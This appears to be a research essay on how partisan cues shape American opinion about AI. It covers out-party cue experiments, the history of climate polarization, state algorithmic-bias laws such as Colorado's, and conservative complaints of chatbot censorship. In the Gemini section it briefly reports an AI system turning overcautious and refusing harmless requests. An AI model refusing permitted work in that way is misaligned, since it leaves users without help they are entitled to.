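Anthony Fowler and William Howell found that people sometimes learn from the other party's leader instead of rejecting that leader's position. They told respondents what each party's leader thought the federal minimum wage should be, and varied the amounts. When the rival leader named a higher wage, respondents tended to prefer a higher wage too.

*How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues?* (Hertz, 2021) repeated this experiment in May 2021 and added questions on national security spending and an infrastructure bill. For each issue, Democrat Nancy Pelosi supported one of three amounts and Republican Mitch McConnell one of three others, which made nine combinations. The main analysis covered 1,210 people who identified with or leaned toward a party, and estimated how much a person's preferred amount rose for each extra dollar a leader supported.

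On the minimum wage, people raised their preferred amount by 22 cents for each extra dollar that either their own party's leader or the rival party's leader supported. Among Republicans alone, Pelosi's figure had a significant effect but McConnell's did not. Hertz notes that most Republicans favored some increase in the minimum wage.

The other two issues produced no significant effects until Hertz removed extreme answers, such as a national security budget below $50 billion, which made up nearly a fifth of the total. On infrastructure, people then moved toward both leaders, by $433 billion for each extra $1 trillion from their own leader and by $239 billion for each extra $1 trillion from the rival. On security spending, they moved only toward their own leader. Removing absurd answers is reasonable, but the infrastructure result depends on it, so the minimum wage result is the more reliable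 replication.

Part of the shift in opinion may not be political. People often answer close to a number they have just seen, whoever suggested it, which would explain why the two effects were equal, at 22 cents each. This habit cannot explain the whole shift, because on infrastructure people gave more weight to their own leader's figure.

The results also conflict less with Nicholson's than they seem to. Nicholson compared an endorsement with no endorsement, whereas everyone in Hertz's experiment saw a position from both leaders, and only the amounts changed. A Republican could dislike a policy more because Pelosi supports it but still take a higher figure from her as a sign that a higher wage is reasonable.

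A survey experiment from September 2023 tested whether a warning about China would divide the parties. The researchers assigned 3,335 Democrats and Republicans to four groups. Three groups read the same summary of American intelligence reports on China's military, spying and trade practices. The researchers attributed the summary to the Biden administration for one group, the Trump administration for another and nonpartisan experts for the third. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then gave their views on military spending, trade with China, scientific exchange with China and financial support for strategic industries.

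The warning increased support for tougher policies in both parties, whoever delivered it. All 24 estimates of its effect (four policies, three messengers and two parties) were positive. None of the gaps between the parties grew by a statistically significant amount. One shrank, because Biden's version raised Democrats' support for limits on scientific exchange more than it raised Republicans'. Trump's version may have widened the gap on military spending slightly, but the estimate was uncertain (p = 0.07).

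The survey's date may matter. Rachel Myrick had run a similar experiment in 2019 and found signs that a warning from the Trump administration pushed the parties further apart. By 2023, both parties' supporters saw China as a greater threat than they had four years earlier, and leaders of both parties had said similar things about it. People then had little partisan reason to reject a warning from the other party, as Zaller's theory predicts when leaders agree. But the shared alarm did not make Democrats and Republicans like or trust each other more on any of the study's four measures.

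For AI, the experiment is evidence that a warning from the other party need not backfire while both parties' leaders accept that the danger is real. It is weaker evidence of what would happen once those leaders began to disagree. Agreement may also be easier to reach about China, a foreign rival, than about the conduct of American companies.

### Cues without a party's name

In most of these experiments, people knew which party or politician supported a policy. But a warning about an AI harm often comes from a researcher or journalist with no stated party, so listeners can only infer one from implicit cues in the topic or wording.

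Banda (2016), in *Issue Ownership, Issue Positions, and Candidate Assessment*, used a 2010 national survey experiment to test what people infer about candidates from the issues they discuss and the positions they take. A topic can suggest the party that owns it, and a position can suggest the party that usually holds it. Banda found that people used the topic to judge a candidate's ideology and positions when they had no better information. Banda's theory predicts that people who also know the candidate's position will ignore the topic and rely on the position, which is easier to interpret. The experiment strongly supported this prediction.

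Real campaigns can provide similar clues. Jones (2017) found that congressional candidates with more extreme positions on immigration were more likely to make the issue a campaign priority. A voter who hears a candidate talk constantly about immigration can therefore reasonably guess the candidate's position. Jones concluded that such cues from Republican candidates moved people toward supporting tighter restrictions in places where immigrants had only recently begun to settle.

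People do not apply every association they hold, however. In *Disputed Ownership*, Goggin and Theodoridis (2016) measured which issues and personal traits Americans associate with each party, then asked people to judge made-up candidates for Congress. People expected a candidate to handle certain issues better because of the candidate's party, but they did not assign traits in the same way, even though they associated some traits with one party. The experiment gave people a candidate's party, whereas an implicit cue on AI leads them to infer the party from the issue. The result is still a reason not to assume that every association affects how people judge a particular speaker.

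Applied to AI, Banda's result suggests that many listeners who guess a speaker's party from the phrase "algorithmic bias" would change their guess if the speaker added that companies should test their own software and that no new law is needed. A clear position could therefore remove an unwanted party label or add one. For example, a call for a new federal regulator might sound Democratic whatever harm it addressed.

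The effect of implicit cues on people's own opinions is less clear. Banda measured how people saw the candidate but did not test whether they then rejected the candidate's view. Nicholson found that naming a politician pushed the other party's supporters away, but naming only the party did not. If so, wording that only hints at a party should have an even weaker effect. Cohen's large effects are therefore a poor guide to what a phrase such as "algorithmic bias" does on its own, and may better describe what happens once well-known politicians adopt it.

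### Climate change as a historical case

Scientific warnings about climate change became partisan over several decades. As with AI, few voters can judge the technical evidence themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that people in this position instinctively turn to party cues, and that these cues are often unreliable.

The partisan division over climate change developed over time. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to act against the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations convention on climate change. The issue became more partisan in 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty on emissions, with Vice President Al Gore as a leading advocate. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after that fall's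 debate. Overall opinion hardly changed, but Democrats moved toward the administration's view and Republicans moved away from it.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty in 2001, and Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* appeared in 2006. Some Republican leaders still supported action, including McCain, who campaigned in 2008 for a limit on emissions. But in 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to create such a limit, and the Senate never passed it. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) used Gallup polls to track public opinion over this period. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, so the partisan gap had grown from 11 points to 41.

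Merkley and Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2020) that Democratic leaders unintentionally caused much of the Republican shift. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a yearly measure of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and a quarterly one from 2001 to 2014. They also used software to measure how often party leaders and other possible influences appeared in news coverage of climate change. Skepticism followed party cues in the news, especially cues from Democrats, both among Republicans and in the public as a whole.

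In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organization, Merkley and Stecula explain how this could happen. Republicans mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians they opposed, which gave them a reason to doubt the warnings. Nicholson found the same effect on a much smaller scale.

The statistical evidence is limited because the yearly series has only 29 points and the quarterly series 56, which makes it hard to separate influences that rose and fell together. Democrats also spoke about climate change most around other events, such as a vote on a bill. To test cause and effect more directly, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online, and the results supported their account. The experiment shows that party cues can affect opinions about climate change, but it cannot show how much of the historical change they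 caused.

Many researchers put more weight on industry. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a small group of scientists, with support from companies and conservative think tanks, cast doubt on research into tobacco smoke and later global warming. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman (2008) identified 141 books that were skeptical about environmental problems and found that more than 92% had links to conservative think tanks. Organized efforts to spread skepticism clearly existed.

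Merkley and Stecula find "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation directly influenced the public, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*. But it could have influenced voters indirectly, by persuading political leaders whose cues then carried their views to the public. A voter who had never read a skeptical book could follow a senator whose staff had. In a recent survey of political elites, Democrats agreed almost unanimously that humans are the main cause of warming, while fewer than half of Republicans did. Indirect influence would not explain why Democratic cues had the stronger connection with skepticism, so the backlash account is still useful.

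Others suggest that Republicans doubted the problem because they disliked the remedies. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion, and tested it in experiments published in 2014. In one, people read a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed policy. When the policy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% when it was a free-market solution. Democrats' answers hardly depended on the policy.

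This is strong evidence that a proposed remedy can change what people believe about a danger, even when the speaker stays the same. Solution aversion is difficult to separate from backlash in the historical record, because Democratic leaders usually named the danger and proposed regulation in the same speech, long before packages such as the Green New Deal. Solution aversion also does not easily explain when the parties split on climate change. Republicans already disliked regulation in the 1980s, when the parties were not far apart on the issue, so something must have made the connection between the danger and the remedy more prominent, most likely party leaders and the bills they sponsored.

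A fourth explanation gives less importance to the news. Jan Magnus, an econometrician, and co-authors modeled American opinion on climate change and found that social pressure shaped it much more than the media did. In their model, concern in Democratic counties would rise slightly, not fall, if people there had only right-wing news. Social pressure and party cues can work together, since an attentive Republican who hears a party leader may repeat the leader's view to neighbors who never watch the news. But if Magnus is right, measures of news coverage miss much of how a division spreads and persists.

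Party cues best explain when the partisan gap over climate change grew, but the evidence does not show how much of the gap they caused. What advocates could do about a similar warning on AI depends partly on why the gap grew. If the main problem was backlash, Republicans needed to hear the warning early from leaders they trusted, but if it was solution aversion, even a trusted Republican who proposed the same regulations might have persuaded few of them.

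## Algorithmic bias as a concern of the left

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system makes more errors about some groups of people than others, or treats some groups worse. Civil rights organizations and Democrats did the most to make it a political issue in the United States, which helps explain why it is associated with the left. Some Republicans have also supported laws to address it. Evidence from legislatures suggests that the parties disagree more about what the government should do to prevent software from discriminating than about whether such discrimination is wrong.

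### How unequal errors became a civil rights issue

It is easy to count how many errors a program makes for each group, but hard to judge whether a difference is unfair. Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants will commit another crime if released before trial. The program assesses 100 people from each of two groups. In group A, 50 people would reoffend, and the program flags 60 people, 40 of them correctly. In group B, 20 would reoffend, and the program flags 24 people, 16 of them correctly.

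In both groups, a flag is correct two-thirds of the time, and the program catches 80% of the people who would reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 harmless people in group A (40%) and only 8 of the 80 harmless people in group B (10%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no program that wrongly flags anyone can have equal rates for both groups on all three measures. The court could reduce the false alarms in group A by requiring a higher score before flagging its members, but it would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. People would disagree about whether the original program or the correction is discriminatory.

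American courts faced a similar dispute long before AI. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could violate the Civil Rights Act of 1964 without intending to, by using a test that excluded Black applicants at a higher rate and had no connection with the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact, as distinct from disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of race or another protected characteristic.

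Civil rights groups later applied these ideas to software. In 2014 a coalition of them published principles for "the era of big data", including fairness in automated decisions. Campaigners often quoted figures from two later studies. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, had received from COMPAS, a program that rates their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Its maker replied that the scores were about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings can be true, as in the example of groups A and B. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned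 men.

In Washington, mainly Democrats took up the issue. In 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required large companies to check their systems for bias. In 2022 the Biden White House listed protection from "algorithmic discrimination" among five principles for AI. By then, voters could connect the issue with Democrats because of what the party's politicians had done, as well as its ties to civil rights groups.

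### Four triggers of party conflict

The Illinois hiring law is one of four cases that Jacobson and colleagues used to study how party conflict enters AI policy. They examined hearings, testimony and votes on AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022, and identified four possible triggers for that conflict.

One trigger for partisan division is how legislators define the problem. They may see software as creating a new problem, such as decisions that nobody can explain, or as worsening an old one, such as racism. Another trigger is the policy tool, such as a duty to notify people or to send regular reports to the state. Who testifies also matters, because testimony from civil rights groups or business associations can signal which side each party should take, while both parties may trust a professor.

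The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem in which people place the issue. A policy subsystem is an established field of policy, such as insurance or criminal justice, together with the people, ideas and remedies that usually dominate it. AI could belong to many subsystems, so advocates can look for the most favorable one. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". For example, a campaigner who wants limits on police software might present the issue as government use of AI, because legislators already have firm views about the police. In venue shopping, by contrast, advocates look for a sympathetic institution, such as a court or a different committee.

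### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored an Idaho bill on pretrial risk assessment programs, the type in the example of groups A and B. The original bill required proof that the programs were free of bias, and supporters told a House committee that the programs could bring racial bias into decisions about release. Representative Hartgen denied that such bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who represented Idaho's criminal defense lawyers, also opposed the bill. He argued that the existing bail system was unfair because it depended on money, and that the bill would obstruct a real reform to prevent a theoretical problem.

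Chaney and other supporters then changed their argument, saying the main problem was that nobody could see how much weight a program gave each factor. Jeff Clayton, who led a trade group for bail insurance companies, urged legislators to require openness whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. The bill narrowly passed the committee. Legislators then removed the bias test, and the full legislature passed the rest unanimously. The law opened the documents behind these programs to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets.

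Supporters also tied the bill to a policy area beyond bail reform, a tactic called subsystem shopping. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. The issue then seemed less about bail reform and more about how far any state agency should rely on software.

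Contrary to what party labels would suggest, the people who raised racial bias in Idaho included a Republican sponsor of the bill and the bail industry, while a defense lawyer minimized the problem. The industry had a commercial interest in the bill, because bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an industry threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation.

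Illinois moved in the opposite direction. It required notice and consent in 2019 and reports on applicants' race in 2021, and the 2021 version lost a small bloc of Republican votes. Businesses had little reason to fight the first version. At one House committee hearing, two of the three witnesses who registered support for it represented the Chamber of Commerce. Representative Wheeler, the Republican who defended the 2021 version, called it "dipping our toe in the water" to learn how employers could use AI fairly.

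A 2021 Colorado bill on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. It required insurers to test their own systems for discrimination and report the results, but did not provide for enforcement. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations testified in favor. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how much racial bias existed in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should correct it.

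A year later, Colorado considered a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, imposed interim rules, and created a group to develop permanent ones. The bill was a stronger intervention than the insurance law, yet some Republicans who had strongly opposed that law voted for the bill. Racial discrimination was only one of several problems that legislators discussed. All six academic witnesses supported the bill, and a representative of the state's police chiefs favored a pause. The only witnesses against it came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Because the bill also covered schools, the debate was less like an ordinary argument about policing.

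| Law | Main problem in the debate | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Public access to documents on pretrial programs | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent for job applicants | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias | Employers' reports on applicants' race and ethnicity | Small Republican bloc opposed |
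| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance | Insurers' own tests and reports | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several, including discrimination | Pause on purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Bills that emphasized racial bias did worse among Republicans than bills that emphasized transparency. The frame may be part of the reason, but in Illinois, Idaho and Colorado other things differed too. When Idaho's supporters stopped talking about bias, the legislature also removed a test that would have been hard to carry out. The two Colorado bills differed in remedy, witnesses and subsystem as well as frame.

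Who a law regulated explains the votes better than how strict it was. Both laws that placed reporting duties on private businesses lost Republican votes, while the laws on courts, police and schools mostly restrained the government. Strictness alone does not explain the votes, because the facial recognition law was stricter than the insurance law. But Idaho's bill also restrained the government, and it barely survived its first committee while supporters were talking about bias. Talk of bias probably had some effect of its own there, though there are too few cases to show how much.

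Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law. Democrats controlled the legislatures in Illinois and Colorado, so a bill there could pass without Republican votes. A similar bill in a Republican state would probably have failed, and the study would then have excluded it. The four cases also predate ChatGPT, when most legislators had heard few partisan cues about AI.

### What officials say about bias and its remedies

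In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues invited all 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI. Only 129 legislative offices in 44 states responded, a response rate of about 2%. Some respondents may have been staff members. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators.

The parties gave similar answers to general questions. Given a choice of two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than a minor obstacle to innovation. Overall, 65% of respondents preferred to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed more on government power. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less likely to favor increasing the government's expertise in AI.

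The agreement is less certain than the disagreement because the sample was small, with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If these were random samples with support near 50%, the margin of error on a partisan gap would be 1.96 × √(0.25/43 + 0.25/84), or about 18 points. The survey could detect a gap of 30 points but would easily miss one of 10. The low response rate adds a source of error that this formula leaves out, because legislators who answer a survey about AI may differ from those who ignore it.

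The survey did not ask how serious algorithmic bias was. The closest question was about police software that predicts crime, and it mentioned civil rights groups' argument that such software increases arrests in minority neighborhoods. Among Democrats, 51% said the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. This gap may not reflect partisan views on bias, because it was slightly larger on autonomous weapons (65% to 29%), and that question did not mention race or discrimination. Existing divisions over the police and the military could explain both results.

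Ordinary voters may not share their representatives' views. Jacobson and colleagues cite a separate survey experiment in which Democrats were more willing than Republicans to support controversial police uses of AI, including crime prediction, even though they trusted the police less.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Overall, 52% thought that auditing AI hiring systems for bias would benefit the country, and Democrats supported such audits more than Republicans. Party made a bigger difference to the policies officials wanted than to the effects they expected from AI. This is some of the best evidence that the parties disagree more about remedies than about harms, although 21% of officials did not know how AI would affect bias and discrimination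 in their community.

How broadly a policy is worded also seems to matter. A larger share, 72%, supported regulation to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". An official who worried only about safety could agree with that, whereas an audit for bias has a narrower purpose and a visible cost to employers. Republican officials' support for regulation in general also rose, from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, while Democrats' support rose from 75% to 84%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is a plausible reason, though Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out others.

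### Why right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more

Bias does not seem to be a concern of the left alone, since right-leaning American news outlets report on it more often than left-leaning ones when they cover harm from AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined nearly 8,000 articles describing such harm, published by 69 American outlets between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the harms into seven categories. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from outlets rated "Right" and 24.9% of articles from outlets rated "Left".

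Algorithmic bias covers unfair treatment and misrepresentation of groups, exposure to toxic content such as hate speech, and systems that work less well for some groups. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of color, and about Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after a facial recognition match. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of color, and that ChatGPT might favor leftists because it was trained on Wikipedia. Some objected that content filters flagged negative comments about women more readily than the same comments about men.

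Many of the right-leaning articles therefore used "bias" to mean political slant rather than discrimination. But the complaint about content filters alleges unequal treatment by sex, as an ordinary civil rights complaint might. Both sides objected to unfair software, but they were usually concerned about different groups. Allaham and colleagues conclude that right-leaning outlets worried less about discrimination against marginalized groups than about the suppression of majority voices.

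The comparison is also less surprising given the sample. Outlets rated "Right" published only 5.8% of the American articles, or about 460, and five websites published 430 of those. One of the five, with 116 articles, was NewsBusters, which aims to expose liberal bias in the media. The left-leaning group included Mashable, a technology and culture site that covers many other subjects. Because the "Left" group was about twice as large, it still produced more articles on discrimination and toxicity, roughly 240 compared with 165. The 36.1% figure is good evidence that some conservative sites cared about unfair AI, but weak evidence about conservative news in general.

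### Colorado's law and the federal response

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination. It applied to "high-risk" systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, health care and similar matters. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Businesses that used the systems had to manage the risks and assess the systems' effects every year.

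Colorado's law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavored people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The definition therefore covered both unintended and deliberate disparities. It exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Opponents attacked the law as a diversity measure, although its title, "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence", did not mention discrimination.

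Democrats promoted the law, but several leading Democrats worried about its cost to business before President Trump attacked it. Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation. Senator Michael Bennet, Attorney General Phil Weiser and three other prominent Democrats had similar concerns and persuaded the legislature in 2025 to delay the law until June 2026, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026).

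In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered too burdensome. The order warned that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, as Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) reported. It named no other state AI law, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Some Republican state legislators still wanted to pass their own AI laws, so opposition to Colorado's law did not imply opposition to all state AI regulation.

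In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law before it took effect. It argued that the law would violate its right to free speech by forcing it to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit Colorado's views on fairness. Two weeks later the U.S. Justice Department (2026) joined the case, arguing instead that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintended disparities and by exempting efforts to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the department's Civil Rights Division, said that such laws infected products with "woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs.

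The Justice Department was itself accusing Colorado of discrimination. As with groups A and B, it considered the correction unfair, while the law's supporters considered the unequal results unfair. The law required companies to guard against discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that it did not expressly require them to put ideology into their models. The dispute was over whether companies could guard against discrimination without favoring some groups.

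Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The new act, Senate Bill 26-189, passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Democrats held about two-thirds of the seats in each chamber, so many Republicans must have voted for it. Polis signed it on May 14, 2026.

The new act dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programs and the annual assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Businesses must instead tell people when they use automated systems in important decisions. A person who receives an unfavorable decision is entitled to an explanation within 30 days. They can also ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

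The act still addresses discrimination. It sets out how courts should divide the blame between developers and users when someone sues under existing discrimination law. It also voids contract terms that would protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of such systems, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Much like Idaho's in 2019, the legislature gave up a specific duty to address bias in exchange for transparency and wide support.

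The change did not satisfy federal officials. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their systems' answers away from what users expect. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that this may deceive consumers, and lists trying to comply with "Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act" as one reason a company might do it. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, replied that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the commission has no authority to override state laws.

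Colorado adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, and the act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. But xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the federal court to block the act. Under an existing court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). As of early December 2026, the act contained neither of the provisions its main opponents chiefly objected to, the duty to prevent unintended disparities and the diversity exemption, but the court could still block it.

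### Harm, word or remedy

The harm itself is the part of the issue least associated with either party. Republicans in Idaho and Illinois spoke in favor of measures against unfair software, local officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI, and writers on conservative websites complained about unfair treatment of groups they cared about. Even the federal case against Colorado rests on the claim that discrimination is wrong. Despite agreeing on that principle, people disagree about whether unequal results count as discrimination when nobody intended them.

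The remedy carries a much stronger party label than the harm does. Republicans objected most when a bill made private businesses measure or report outcomes by race, and much less when it required notice or restrained the government. A duty to equalize results also forces legislators to choose between competing ideas of fairness, while a notice requirement does not. Some of the apparent doubt about the harm may therefore be solution aversion, as in the experiment where Republicans' acceptance of a climate forecast depended on the proposed policy.

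Words such as "bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" probably add to the division, as the committee debate in Idaho suggests, but none of these cases isolates their effect. An experiment could test this by describing a bill as either a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" or a rule against unfair software errors, and separately varying whether it required notice or reports by race. If the remedy mattered most, Republicans would respond more to the change in requirements than to the change in wording.

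The balance may also have shifted since 2025. Idaho legislators heard about a topic that was only implicitly tied to a party, whereas Americans who follow the news have now heard Trump and the Justice Department attack "algorithmic discrimination" laws directly. The commission kept criticizing Colorado after the legislature removed the disputed duty, which suggests that a law can keep its party label after losing the provision most responsible for that label.

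## Censorship and political slant as concerns of the right

Republican politicians have led the campaign against AI censorship, so the complaint tends to sound conservative. Democrats and civil liberties groups also object when they think someone powerful is controlling what chatbots tell people, but they usually blame someone else. The right is closely associated with accusations against liberal technology companies and the Biden administration, but much less clearly with concern for free speech in general.

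### Slanted answers, removed posts and official pressure

People use "censorship" to mean three things. The first is a chatbot refusing a request or giving a politically slanted answer. In early 2023, for example, users found that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump. The second is a social media platform using AI to find posts and remove or hide them. The third is government officials pressing a company to do either.

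Automated moderation can take away a person's audience, while a slanted answer still leaves users free to say what they like. Only government pressure clearly raises a constitutional question, because the First Amendment restricts the government and not private companies. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid a subject doesn't violate the Constitution. It may be exercising its own freedom of speech, as xAI argued when it sued Colorado.

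The complaints also require different evidence. Anyone can look for slant by asking a chatbot matching questions about both parties. Unfair moderation is harder to show without a record of what the platform removed, and letters, emails or witnesses usually reveal official pressure. Evidence for one complaint therefore does little to support the others, although politicians often present them together.

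### From social media to Gemini

Republicans made these complaints about social media companies before chatbots became popular. In October 2020 Twitter and Facebook limited the spread of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop, and in January 2021 both companies suspended Trump after the attack on the Capitol. Many conservatives took these decisions as proof that Silicon Valley was working against them.

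Most Democrats shared the suspicion too. In a 2020 poll by the Pew Research Center, 90% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats thought it likely that social media sites censored political views on purpose. By 2024 the figures were 93% and 74%, so the partisan gap had shrunk from 31 points to 19.

Republicans in Congress concentrated on pressure from government officials. In May 2024 they published a staff report arguing that the Biden White House had coerced Facebook, Google and Amazon into censoring posts, videos and books. Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in response by the end of 2021, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024). A month after the report, the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over similar pressure, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown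 that officials caused their injuries. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

By then the committee had extended the complaint to AI. Representative Harriet Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, describes a February 2024 report that accused the National Science Foundation of giving universities and nonprofit groups grants to develop AI tools that could censor online speech "at scale".

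Later that month, conservatives got a more vivid example from Google's Gemini. Users who asked it for pictures of America's founders, Vikings or popes received images of women and people of color. A request for German soldiers in 1943 produced people of color in Nazi-era uniforms. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

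Earlier image generators tended to draw white men when asked for a doctor or a chief executive, a known form of algorithmic bias that Google had been trying to avoid. Conservatives saw its correction as biased. Unlike many accusations of slant, this one did not depend on the viewer's politics, because the pictures were historically false and Google admitted it. But Google's explanation did not suggest that the government had asked for the change, so the episode is evidence of slanted output, not of official pressure.

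In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, looking for official pressure on them. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression (Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The request covered five years and included efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" (Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, which calls the letters subpoenas). Jordan treated companies' discussions of these subjects with the White House as possible evidence of censorship, while civil rights groups saw them as attempts to prevent discrimination.

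### What the "woke AI" order requires

Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. He said the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets two conditions for federal agencies' purchases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids it to manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

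The order's definition of DEI mixes errors of fact with contested ideas. It includes false images of historical figures, and the order's introduction cites the Gemini pictures without naming Google. It also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Almost everyone would call a picture of a Black Nazi soldier inaccurate, but whether readers consider an answer biased for relying on the idea of systemic racism depends much more on their politics.

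Agencies enforce the order through contracts. If a vendor breaks the conditions and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system. But the order allows a vendor to be open about its model's ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the model's standing instructions. It also tells officials to avoid overly detailed rules and to make exceptions for national security.

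The Office of Management and Budget issued detailed guidance in December 2025, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report biased answers. They must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, help for users, and a channel for complaints. For more sensitive uses, they can also request the results of bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics, and details of any change the vendor made to comply with a state or foreign law. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

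These requirements are mostly paperwork. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance is therefore a less intrusive form of government control than the order's title suggests, but also a less reliable protection against slant.

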